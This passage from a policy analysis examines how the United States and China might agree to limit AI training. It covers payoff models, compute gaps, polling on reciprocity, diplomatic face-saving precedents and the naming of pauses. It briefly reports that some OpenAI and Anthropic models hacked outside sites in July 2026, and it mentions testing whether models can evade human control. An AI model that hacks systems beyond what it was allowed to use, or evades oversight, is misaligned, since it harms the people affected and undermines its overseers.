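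The thresholds fall if winning matters less. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8, and doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect. A large lead produces a fourth outcome, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. The follower is then harder to persuade than the leader. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning, it would pause if its rival did, even if losing control did no extra harm, while the follower would keep racing until that harm reached about 3.6.

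The model doesn't show that any government is near these thresholds. In the model, both states know the cost of losing control, whereas real governments act on their own estimates. Roussel and colleagues argue separately that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and government action since 2023. They count President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as a sign of official concern, but Trump revoked it in January 2025 and has since dismissed such fears.

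The moratorium in the model is also closer to slow, careful development than to a ban, because a state that pauses can still win the prize. MIRI's draft treaty would deny both states the prize while it was in force, which would give them less reason to accept it.

### Equal wording, unequal effects

The same wording can impose very different burdens on unequal states. Suppose state A has 10 units of computing power for AI and state B has 4. Each rule below could begin with "Each Party shall".

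| Rule | A may have | B may have | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit yet | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Freeze at present levels | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Cut by half | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Ceiling of 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Under the freeze, neither state gives up anything it has, but A keeps its lead and B loses its chance to catch up. Halving both totals narrows the difference, but A still has two and a half times as much as B. The common ceiling requires A to give up 4 units and allows B to add 2. A would probably call the freeze fair, while B would probably call the ceiling fair and may value it partly because parity is a form of status.

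The real figures are more lopsided. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from the American research group Epoch AI. Another Epoch AI dataset puts the training of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a speculative estimate, and that of DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. Under the MIRI draft, both companies would face the same ceiling of 10²⁴, so the American company, xAI, would have to make such a run 500 times smaller and DeepSeek only four times smaller.

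A freeze on new training would raise the opposite objection in Beijing. It would stop Chinese companies while their best models were still behind, and the Americans could go on using better ones. How much this matters depends on how far behind the Chinese models are.

### How far behind is China?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the frontier. Epoch AI calculated an average gap of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind (CAISI 2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate of three to six months for models that anyone can download, which include many of China's best. It also reported that the gap could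 widen to nine months as the United States tightened chip controls and American companies made it harder to train rival models on their systems' answers.

Percentages make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index had found a difference of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. In October the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3%, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). But Tom's Hardware quoted scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a difference of 28%. A percentage depends on the test and its scale, so none of these figures measures the leader's military or economic advantage.

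The gap also changes quickly and varies by skill. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Even in July, British and American government testers found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models at cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A treaty that took months to negotiate could therefore freeze a different gap from the one governments had in mind when they began.

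A country that expects to catch up in AI has little reason to accept a freeze. Politicians describe the gap between American and Chinese AI in ways that suit their policies. Trump said in September that America was at least a year ahead. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had said in June that the lead was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Chinese state media stress that the gap is narrowing. Chinese AI executives, unlike some of their American counterparts, have generally not advocated slowing down for safety, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

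Americans who favour slowing down disagree about how large a lead they would need first. Amodei has written that the size of the lead over China limits how much American companies can slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the obstacle is largely psychological, because China's other apparent strengths keep Americans worried whatever tests show about the AI lead. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use the extra power for AI without enough advanced chips. If Qian is right, a wider lead may never make Washington comfortable, but a verified limit on both sides would not depend on a lead.

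The present gap may also be a poor guide to what would happen if only one side slowed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that Chinese models partly depend on American ones, through smuggled chips and through training on American models' output. If American development slowed, Chinese developers would lose some of that help. In the two-state example, this would lower the follower's payoff from racing alone. If that payoff fell from 4 to below 3, the follower would have no reason to cheat, even without monitoring.

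### What Americans and Chinese think of reciprocity

Surveys in the United States and China show that people care about what the other country does, but less consistently than the payoff example suggests. For *Effect of reciprocity on public opinion of international climate treaties* (2019), Stroik, Chakraborty and colleagues asked American and Chinese students and other adults whether their country should sign a treaty to cut greenhouse gases. Telling them that the other country would not sign lowered average support in both countries.

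The news that the other country would sign had a weaker effect. It raised support among American adults but not among American students. Chinese support fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that some Chinese respondents did not think the two countries would be making equal sacrifices by signing. In 2012 the average American was responsible for about 20 tons of emissions a year and the average Chinese person for 8. Beijing could similarly argue that an equal freeze on AI would be unfair.

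Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*. They asked 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary climate agreements, five times each. Beforehand, some respondents learned whether other countries were burning more or less coal. This information had almost no effect on Chinese preferences. In one case, learning that Britain was burning more coal lowered the chance that respondents would choose the most popular agreement by 12 percentage points, but that chance stayed above 75%.

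Those results don't show that people would accept a treaty whatever their rivals did. Respondents had to pick one of two agreements, so they couldn't reject both because of other countries' behaviour. Most Chinese respondents also misread the information about their own country's coal use, although excluding them made little difference. And burning less coal cleans a country's own air even if nobody else cuts back, whereas a government that limits its AI research alone may get some extra safety, but doing so doesn't protect it from a rival's system.

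Respondents preferred agreements that included the other large emitters. Americans cared particularly about including China, and Chinese respondents gave more weight to legal status. Agreements with weaker legal force and enforcement were less popular in both countries.

Later experiments in the two countries found a similar asymmetry. According to *Domestic provision of global public goods*, people favoured more action at home when they learned that other countries were cutting emissions, but did not always favour less when they learned that emissions elsewhere were rising. *Unilateral or reciprocal climate policy?* reports strong Chinese support for acting regardless of what other countries do. People in the West seem to favour exact matching. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* found that support in France, Germany, Britain and the United States rose most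 when a household's costs were the same as the average abroad. When costs differed, support depended little on who paid more.

Parallel 2023 surveys of 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese about the trade war tested step-by-step reciprocation more directly. Respondents read that one country had removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods and how the other had responded. They then said whether they approved of how their own country had handled the situation. When China moved first, 72% of Americans approved of an equal American cut, while 45% approved of making none.

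The results for a country that moved first were less encouraging for anyone planning a small opening concession.

| The other side's reply to a $100 billion cut | Americans approving of their country's handling | Chinese approving of theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Removes tariffs on $100 billion | 79% | 76% |
| Removes tariffs on $50 billion | 63% | 67% |
| Removes none | 60% | 63% |

A half-sized reply earned little more approval than no reply, and the differences between the two (the bottom two rows) were not statistically significant. A larger reply of $150 billion earned no more approval than an equal one. Concessions are easy to match when both sides can count them in dollars, but if Washington gave notice of a training run and Beijing replied with a summary of its safety rules, American voters might disagree about whether China had matched the concession.

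One country's uncooperative behaviour can also reduce support for cooperating with every country. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) reports a series of experiments, each with around 3,000 Chinese internet users. Some participants read a reminder that the United States had raised trade barriers, and all of them then said what China should do with its own barriers.

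| When | Favoured higher barriers, no reminder | Favoured higher barriers after the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 13% | 26% |
| July–August 2019 | 53% | 68% |
| April–May 2021 | 52% | 70% |

The escalation of the trade war in May 2019 probably caused much of the overall rise between April and July. The reminder had a similar effect under Trump and Biden, and the amount of news people followed did not consistently change it. Steinberg and Tan estimate that only a small part of the effect came from a wish to retaliate against the United States, and that the rest was a wider loss of enthusiasm for trade. In two parallel experiments on high technology, people reminded of American restrictions were much less likely to favour cooperation with foreign firms.

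Mentioning an existing legal commitment somewhat weakened the reaction to American tariffs. In the summer 2019 survey, people who read about American tariffs and also read that raising tariffs would violate World Trade Organization rules were 0.4 points more favourable to open trade, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who read only about the American tariffs. They were still less favourable than people who had read neither.

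If attitudes to AI work the same way, an American chip restriction could weaken Chinese public support for an AI agreement even if the agreement's terms stayed the same. But the participants were younger and better educated than the average Chinese citizen, and they were not deciding for the government. Xi, for instance, still met Trump in Shenzhen after the new chip rules.

People in different countries respond to reciprocity differently. *When to Not Respond in Kind?* describes experiments with over 3,000 people in the United States and Turkey, in which Americans rewarded cooperation more than they punished its absence, while Turks did the opposite. All these experiments varied what another country did or what an agreement required, so they give little support to the idea that a government could win over voters by calling an unmatched obligation "reciprocal".

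### Acting in parallel

Governments could also avoid the problem of matching duties by not creating any. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes that each country make its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls this "AI safety in parallel" and thinks a binding agreement with real force is probably impossible for now.

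The two sides would still talk, and they could warn each other about new threats and share methods of testing whether a model can design a virus or evade human control. Some tests also reveal how to build the dangerous ability they test for, so Sheehan would share only techniques that mostly improve safety. If a method made models 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to use it. The United States could also learn from how China registers and tests models, without copying its censorship.

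Sheehan doesn't expect the two governments to trust each other. A Chinese official's assurance that Beijing takes a risk seriously proves little, but hours of detailed discussion can reveal whether officials have thought about that risk. Without such contact, each government is likely to assume that the other has abandoned safety to win. Like Singer, Sheehan opposes trading chips for safety promises, because a country that adopts safety measures as a reluctant concession will probably implement them badly.

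Parallel action suits measures that benefit a country even if its rival does nothing. A government that tests its own models for dangerous behaviour protects its own citizens first, so it needs no promise from abroad. But in the payoff example, restraining alone is worth 0, and a state that restrains out of self-interest would stop as soon as it thought the other was racing. Parallel action therefore gives a government little reason to accept a burdensome cap on training.

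The obvious objection to parallel action is that it binds neither country. Either could drop its safety rules after an election or a breakthrough without breaking a promise to the other or giving the notice that a treaty's exit clause would require. Talks might reveal the change, but they would give the other side no right to inspect and no legal claim. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a possible bonus and concedes that the approach may be insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. The chief advantage of parallel action is that the two governments can begin without first agreeing on what would count as an equal sacrifice.

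## Can status and face-saving replace material gains?

A government might refuse a limit it thinks is fair because signing would look like surrender. Diplomats use "face" to mean a government's public standing, especially its reputation for not giving way under pressure. A face-saving formula is wording or procedure that lets a government concede without appearing to have lost. A government that gains status, through recognition or prestige, can go further and present the agreement as a win.

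### Ways to protect face

Two governments can announce their concessions together so that neither appears to have given way first, as Barack Obama and Xi Jinping did with their greenhouse gas emissions targets in Beijing in November 2014. A neutral sponsor can offer a proposal that came from neither side, which may also reduce reactive devaluation, the tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it. In January 1981, Iran released 52 American hostages under a settlement issued as declarations by Algeria. The United States and Iran each accepted Algeria's text, so neither had to sign a treaty with the other.

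A government can also give the other side the credit, describe a concession as a policy it had already chosen, or keep it out of any published text. American officials used or considered all three, along with a neutral sponsor, when they settled the Cuban missile crisis.

### The missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The United States had its own nuclear missiles, called Jupiters, in Turkey and Italy. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, implied in a letter that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. In a second letter the next day, he also demanded that the United States remove the Jupiters from Turkey. President Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of the first letter and sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to discuss Turkey privately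 with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

*Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962) reports that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in removing the missiles, and that his greatest difficulty was "the public discussion of the issue". NATO had formally approved the deployment, and Robert Kennedy feared that announcing a withdrawal under Soviet pressure would tear the alliance apart. He asked for four to five months and for secrecy.

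Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he was removing the missiles from Cuba, and sent a private letter to put the bargain over Turkey in writing. Robert Kennedy returned the letter and offered only his word. He told the Soviet ambassador that such a document might surface one day and do "irreparable harm to my political career" (Dobrynin, 1962, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*).

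The two sides also described the promise differently. Dobrynin called it an "understanding". In memoirs excerpted by the National Security Archive, Kennedy's senior advisers McGeorge Bundy and Dean Rusk presented it as advance information about a withdrawal that the president already wanted. Bundy added that any Soviet mention of the promise would have cancelled it.

Kennedy was willing to remove the Jupiter missiles but not to be seen trading them. The United States had to remove the same missiles in the same few months whether or not the removal was presented as a trade, which makes this a rare case in which only the presentation varied.

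Kennedy might have accepted an open trade if someone neutral had proposed it. Rusk disclosed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a fallback in which a former UN official, Andrew Cordier, would give the UN secretary-general a statement calling for the swap. Kennedy never had to use this plan, and the evidence for it is mainly Rusk's memory. The secret promise's influence on Khrushchev is also hard to judge, because Robert Kennedy had warned in the same conversation that the United States might bomb the Cuban bases. Khrushchev later called the promise "symbolic", since the Jupiters were already obsolete.

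Protecting Kennedy's face created a problem for his allies, who valued the missiles as a sign of their importance. Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes how American officials presented the withdrawal as modernisation, with Polaris submarines replacing an outdated weapon. The US ambassador in Rome suggested giving Italy credit for easing East–West tension and publicly emphasising its role in NATO. Turkey was harder to persuade. Its defence minister said the withdrawal would leave the country in a condition of "aloneness", and Washington offered earlier delivery of fighter-bombers if Turkey cooperated. The National Security Archive (2023) has documented that the US Air Force was still unaware of the deal when it dismantled the Jupiters in April 1963.

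### What the secrecy cost

The secrecy hurt Khrushchev first. He could not mention the Jupiters, so he appeared to have retreated in return for a vague promise about Cuba. Dobrynin, quoted in Atomic Photographers' *Cuban Missile Crisis*, said Soviet leaders felt the outcome as a blow to their prestige "bordering on humiliation". It contributed to Khrushchev's fall two years later, although his colleagues had many other complaints about him. An unpublished concession protects the government that makes it but leaves the government that receives it with nothing to show its own public.

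Kennedy also had to lie to keep the secret. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) recounts that he told former president Harry Truman he had rejected the demand about Turkey. Adlai Stevenson, his UN ambassador, had urged a missile trade during the crisis. Kennedy then secretly edited a magazine article that accused Stevenson of having "wanted a Munich", a reference to the appeasement of Hitler in 1938. Robert Kennedy's diary recorded the deal, but former presidential aide Theodore Sorensen removed the passage before publication in 1969 and admitted doing so only twenty years later.

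The most serious charge against the cover-up is that later leaders learned the wrong lesson from it. In *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, Schwarz (2013) argues that it taught a generation of American officials that firmness and military threats had won, and connects this belief to the war in Vietnam. Lyndon Johnson, who escalated that war as president, never learned of the trade, although he had been Kennedy's vice president. The foreign policy analyst Leslie Gelb says in an interview, Gelb and Gwertzman's *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis*, that the myth made it harder for presidents to compromise with enemies. In *Of Myths and Missiles*, the former American diplomat Stephen Sestanovich disputes Gelb's account. The effect is difficult to prove, because American leaders had many other reasons to want to look tough during the Cold War.

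Secrecy is even less suited to a binding AI agreement. A legislature cannot approve a promise it has not seen, and the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties for publication. Kennedy's promise was political and depended on two men's word. Washington and Beijing could still attach a secret understanding to a published AI treaty, but many of the likely concessions would be visible. For example, chip companies report their sales to investors, so Washington could not ease its export controls for long without anyone noticing.

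### Recognition, seats and authorship

A government gains status when others recognise it as an equal, give it a seat on a governing body or a headquarters to host, or let it write the rules. These gains are not material, but they can bring power. The host of an organisation has more influence over its staff and agenda, and the government that writes the first draft of a rule sets the starting point for negotiation.

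Status is easiest to give when the two sides value it differently. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) uses the example of the American table tennis team that visited China in 1971 and lost match after match. Table tennis mattered to national prestige in China but was a basement pastime in the United States, so the Americans gave their hosts something valuable while giving up almost nothing themselves. The visit helped open the way for President Richard Nixon's trip to Beijing the following year.

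Governments are less willing to recognize a rival as an equal when they want to stay ahead of it. According to Schwarz, Kennedy complained in 1962 that the missiles in Cuba made the Soviets look "coequal with us", even though his advisers thought the missiles barely changed the military balance. An American president who promises voters a lead in AI may similarly find it awkward to sign a treaty that describes China as an equal AI power, whatever limits the treaty sets.

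### Iran's claimed right to enrich uranium

For about a decade, Iran and the United States argued over the word "right". The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an inalienable right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes but does not mention enrichment. Iran insisted that this right included enriching uranium on its own soil, and the United States denied it. Enriched uranium can fuel power stations and, if enriched further, can be used in bombs. In 2012, according to Gelb, Washington's formal position was still that Iran could not enrich any uranium.

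Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, reached an interim nuclear deal in Geneva in November 2013, after secret American–Iranian talks hosted by Oman. The deal reaffirmed Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a separate passage, a final settlement would include an enrichment programme within mutually agreed limits, but the text never mentioned a "right to enrich". US Secretary of State John Kerry could so announce that the deal recognised no such right, while Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, told Iranians that the world had accepted their nuclear rights. The deal also described each side's steps as voluntary, which let Iran present its limits as its own choice.

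The wording helped both governments defend the deal at home, but both had also made substantive concessions. Washington had dropped its demand for zero enrichment. Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5% and to dilute or convert its more highly enriched stock, and it received sanctions relief that American officials valued at about $7 billion. We can't tell from this case whether the sanctions relief or the careful wording would have been enough on its own. The ambiguity over whether Iran had a right to enrich did little damage because the limits were exact. Inspectors could measure whether uranium was enriched above 5% without settling that question.

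An AI treaty could use the same structure. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. The treaty's preamble could affirm every state's right to benefit from AI, and a later article could set an exact training cap. But recognising that right would be more than framing if a government could later cite it against the cap, so drafters would need to state whether the right or the cap takes priority.

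### When money makes things worse

Psychologists have tested whether symbolic gestures can achieve what material offers cannot when people hold sacred values, which they refuse to trade for any material benefit. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed three groups in the West Bank and Gaza about hypothetical peace deals. All participants opposed the compromises, but only some held the disputed land or rights sacred.

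The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a deal. In the basic version for Israeli settlers, there would be two states, and Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank but absorb no Palestinian refugees. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. Instead of money, the third added that the Palestinians would give up any claim to their right to return to Israel, which is sacred to them. This concession was largely symbolic because the basic version already kept refugees out of Israel.

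The material offers reduced opposition among people who did not hold the issue sacred, as an economist would expect, but increased anger and support for violence among those who did. Two of the added benefits were a life of peace and prosperity rather than money. Symbolic concessions from the other side reduced anger and support for violence among people with sacred values.

| Group | People surveyed | Held the issue sacred | Effect of a symbolic concession on those people |
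|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli settlers | 601 | 46% | Odds of intense support for violence fell to a quarter |
| Palestinian refugees | 535 | About 80% | Odds of feeling joy at a suicide attack fell by almost half |
| Palestinian students | 719 | 54% | Odds of intense anger and disgust fell by almost half |

The symbolic concessions did not make people more confident that the deals would work, so respondents were probably reacting to the gesture itself. But Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, and a person can be less angry about a treaty and still vote against it. They report lower average support for violence among settlers and refugees but not students, and the result for settlers was of borderline statistical significance.

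Ginges and Atran, from the same circle of researchers, found a similar reaction in Indonesia. Students at Islamic schools there were less willing to compromise over religious law when offered material incentives, according to Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*. Replications by unconnected teams would make the finding more secure.

The experiments on Iran's nuclear programme are closer to arms control. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) reports an online survey of 1,997 Iranians, just over half of them living in Iran, about a deal between Iran and Israel. In every version, both countries would give up their nuclear programmes and surrender their facilities to the UN. One version added $40 billion for Iran, and another threatened more sanctions if Iran refused. The deal concerned nuclear energy for 1,418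 participants and nuclear weapons for the other 579.

Only 14% of the energy group held the programme sacred. Among them, adding either the money or the threat lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. Neither affected the rest of the group. In the weapons group, the money and the threat had no detectable effect, even on people who held the programme sacred. Participants were also more likely to believe that Iran needed nuclear energy to be treated with respect than to believe it needed nuclear weapons.

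These results suggest that the stated purpose of a programme can affect how people react to an offer. But only 75 people in the weapons group held the programme sacred, and the contrast between the two experiments was not statistically significant. Dehghani and colleagues did not test a symbolic concession, such as recognising Iran's right to enrich, so they showed that material offers can fail but not that status would succeed. People who held the programme sacred tended to feel closer to the government, which could give this small minority more influence. Even so, three years later Iran's leaders accepted limits in return for sanctions relief.

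### Symbols before money

Leaders seem to want both symbolic and material gains. In early 2007 Atran, Axelrod and their colleagues put similar trade-offs to senior Israeli and Palestinian politicians, who reacted to material offers much as the public did but saw a symbolic concession as only a condition for starting serious talks. Musa Abu Marzouk, a leader of the Palestinian movement Hamas, said an apology was important "but only as a beginning", because people had also lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, wanted a border that kept Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles, as well as changes to Palestinian textbooks. These answers may have been bargaining positions, but they fit what happened in 1962 and 2013, when respectful presentation accompanied a material exchange.

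The order in which a state offers symbolic and material concessions can matter. In 1951 Israel urgently needed money but refused to discuss German payments for Nazi crimes until Germany publicly expressed contrition. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer acknowledged the "immeasurable suffering" of the Jews in a speech to parliament that September. A year later West Germany agreed to provide Israel with goods and services worth three billion marks. The speech allowed Israel to accept this compensation without treating it as payment for forgiveness, but did not replace it.

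Gestures can also backfire if they seem insincere. In 2000, Madeleine Albright, then US secretary of state, came close to apologizing to Iran, but she also remarked that unelected people controlled its army and courts. A former Iranian diplomat told Atran and Axelrod that Iranian leaders took this remark as a call for a coup. The US government risked a milder version of this problem in 2026, when it published a commitment to "respect" for China in September and tightened its chip controls in November.

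### Is AI leadership sacred?

Most of the evidence suggests that the American and Chinese governments treat leadership in AI as an ordinary interest, though a very important one. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A leader who held America's advantage sacred would not have put a price on part of it. When Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, his stated reason was that the United States was ahead, which is also an argument about costs and benefits.

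China's behaviour is harder to interpret. In 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington had just allowed back on sale. This could look like a refusal to trade the principle of self-reliance for chips, but Beijing also had practical reasons, since it wanted to support its own chipmakers and feared depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

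A better test would ask officials what Dehghani and colleagues asked Iranians, whether their country should give up its programme if the benefits were great enough. If most said yes, negotiators could concentrate on the size of the benefits. The Iranian case also shows that a fairly new technology can become sacred to some people after years of official speeches about national rights. In both countries, national sovereignty may already be closer to a sacred value than AI leadership is. If so, a cap on training might be negotiable, but foreign inspectors might provoke anger that offers of money would make worse.

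### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has put equality at the centre of its AI diplomacy. In June 2026 foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called for an "open, equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI, according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based there. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders and describes WAICO as outside the UN system.

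The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, nevertheless attended the signing. The next day he told the conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi said WAICO answered the call of developing countries, the "Global South". China therefore gains a headquarters and authorship of the founding rules, and the other members gain founding-member status in a field where they have had little say.

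These signatures don't show that status can persuade a state to accept a burdensome obligation. The aims reported for WAICO are cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. They include no limit on training AI models and no duty to disclose incidents, so the founders seem to have given up very little. Xi also offered developing countries a small material benefit: 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years.

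The language of equality also includes a material demand. At the same conference, Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above other countries'. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) connects these remarks to American restrictions on chip exports. If an American negotiator offered Beijing only the word "non-discriminatory", Chinese officials could reasonably ask why the chip controls were still in place.

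Recognition could still make a limit easier for China to accept. The MIRI draft treaty would give China the same veto as the United States on the Executive Council, which is more substantial equality than preamble language could offer. But this arrangement would also put every other country below those two, which is what Guterres objected to in Shanghai. A treaty run through WAICO would instead create a status problem for the United States, which would be joining an organisation that China founded and hosts.

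### Chips for safety

The main argument for "chips for safety", in which the United States would loosen its chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments, is that it offers China something it has asked for. The United States could release the chips in stages and stop if China broke its promises. It could also make each sale conditional on monitoring where the chips are and how their owners use them, which would help with verification.

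The main argument against trading chips for restraint is that the chips would give China what it needs to race toward more powerful AI, and Washington could not easily recover them if China cheated. Singer opposes the trade and argues that China increasingly has its own reasons to manage extreme risks. He cites the Shanghai AI Lab, which has developed tests for such risks and obtained results that an Anthropic co-founder called similar to his own company's. If China would do this testing anyway, the United States would be giving up chips for nothing, and Beijing might learn to hold back on safety until it was offered something in return.

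Singer's argument is stronger for testing than for a cap on training, because self-interest alone is unlikely to bring about a cap. Some material compensation is therefore easier to defend for a cap, though it need not be chips. For example, Washington could offer lower tariffs without adding to China's computing power.

The value of the offer may also be shrinking. According to InfoCom, Nvidia stated in its annual report that it had been effectively shut out of China's data-centre market by the end of its 2026 financial year, and that its exclusion had helped competitors build up their own customers and developers. At the Shanghai conference, Huawei showed a new system for training large models. Chinese developers still want American chips, but as domestic alternatives improve, Beijing has less reason to accept limits in exchange for American ones.

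### Sharing the benefits of AI

Benefit-sharing means that countries that agree to limit their own AI development get something in return, such as cheap access to models, computing time, medical discoveries or a share of AI revenue. It suits countries without leading AI companies, because a training cap barely restricts them today but could leave them permanently dependent on the countries that have such companies.

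China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol on ozone, arguing that poorer countries should not have to pay for a problem that richer ones had caused. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund changed the deal materially and also met a complaint about fairness, so it may have worked in both ways.

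Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s on the understanding that India would use it peacefully, but India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. Access to a powerful AI model could likewise help a country's hackers as well as its hospitals. Sharing the results of AI, such as a new drug, is safer than sharing the system used to discover it, but recipients may resent this as charity that leaves them dependent. China's emphasis on equality appeals to that resentment.

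Benefit-sharing would also do less to persuade the United States or China, which would be expected to provide most of the benefits. In return, they would get wider participation in the limits and perhaps the prestige of leading the effort. That may justify paying for a fund or a training programme, but it is unlikely to compensate either government for giving up a lead or a chance to catch up.

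## Does it matter whether a limit is called a pause?

Two very similar limits on AI have gone by different names. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed a "pause" on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, "until we know how to build them safely". In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed American voters about a rule barring systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), calls this rule an "outright ban". The "pause" is stricter, because it would have stopped developers from training today's leading models, which are more powerful than GPT-4.

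### What the names suggest

None of the common names for a limit has a fixed legal meaning, so whichever name drafters use, they have to state which activity stops, above what level, until when, and who decides. But officials and voters often hear the name, with its everyday associations, before they read the terms.

| Name | Duration | Scope | Who seems to have to prove something |
|---|---|---|---|
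| Pause | Short, with a restart expected | An activity already under way | Whoever wants to prolong it |
| Moratorium | Temporary, by formal decision | A whole class of activity | Whoever has to satisfy the review |
| Freeze | Open-ended | Everything stays at its present level | Whoever wants to go higher |
| Threshold | No end date | Only activity above a set level | Depends on what crossing it triggers |
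| Red line | Permanent | One act or capability | Whoever says a state has crossed it |
| Ban | Permanent unless repealed | Everything in the definition | Whoever wants an exception |

A pause sounds as if it will end by itself, so anyone who wants to extend it has to justify the extension, whereas under a ban anyone who wants an exception has to justify the exception. A freeze sounds even-handed but favours whoever is ahead. A red line invites accusations, which may be why Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would postpone red lines until the two governments have rebuilt some trust.

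AI companies have mostly preferred the word "pacing". The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training new models in July 2026 after some of their models hacked outside sites, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Both companies then wrote in favour of coordinated pacing, but neither instituted a formal pause.

### How the proposals word the duty

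MIRI's researchers use several names for their proposal. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher introduced it as a treaty to "pause AI development". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has stricter operative wording, under which each party agrees to "ban and prohibit" training above the limit. The draft uses "pause" for a narrower power. If a smaller, approved training run shows worrying abilities, the treaty's agency can stop it until the agency considers the run safe.

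Calling the whole agreement a pause would make it sound shorter and broader than it is. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades". But people could still use existing AI, developers could train small models without permission, and two-thirds of the treaty's council could authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology.

The draft also puts the burden of proof on developers. Unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a laboratory could not defend itself by saying that it had a different aim, such as building a better weather model.

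Finke writes that a cap on computing power alone "will not pause AI development", because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that developers can still train. To limit these improvements, MIRI's draft would also restrict research on algorithms, which makes it a much broader obligation than a training cap.

The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would not stop any AI development when it took effect. Crossing a compute threshold would trigger audits, and a network of public AI safety institutes would have "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". A government can learn very little about how strict such a rule is from the word "threshold". In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the level at which regulation starts ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The European Union's AI Act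 also uses 10²⁵, but a developer that crosses it only takes on extra safety duties.

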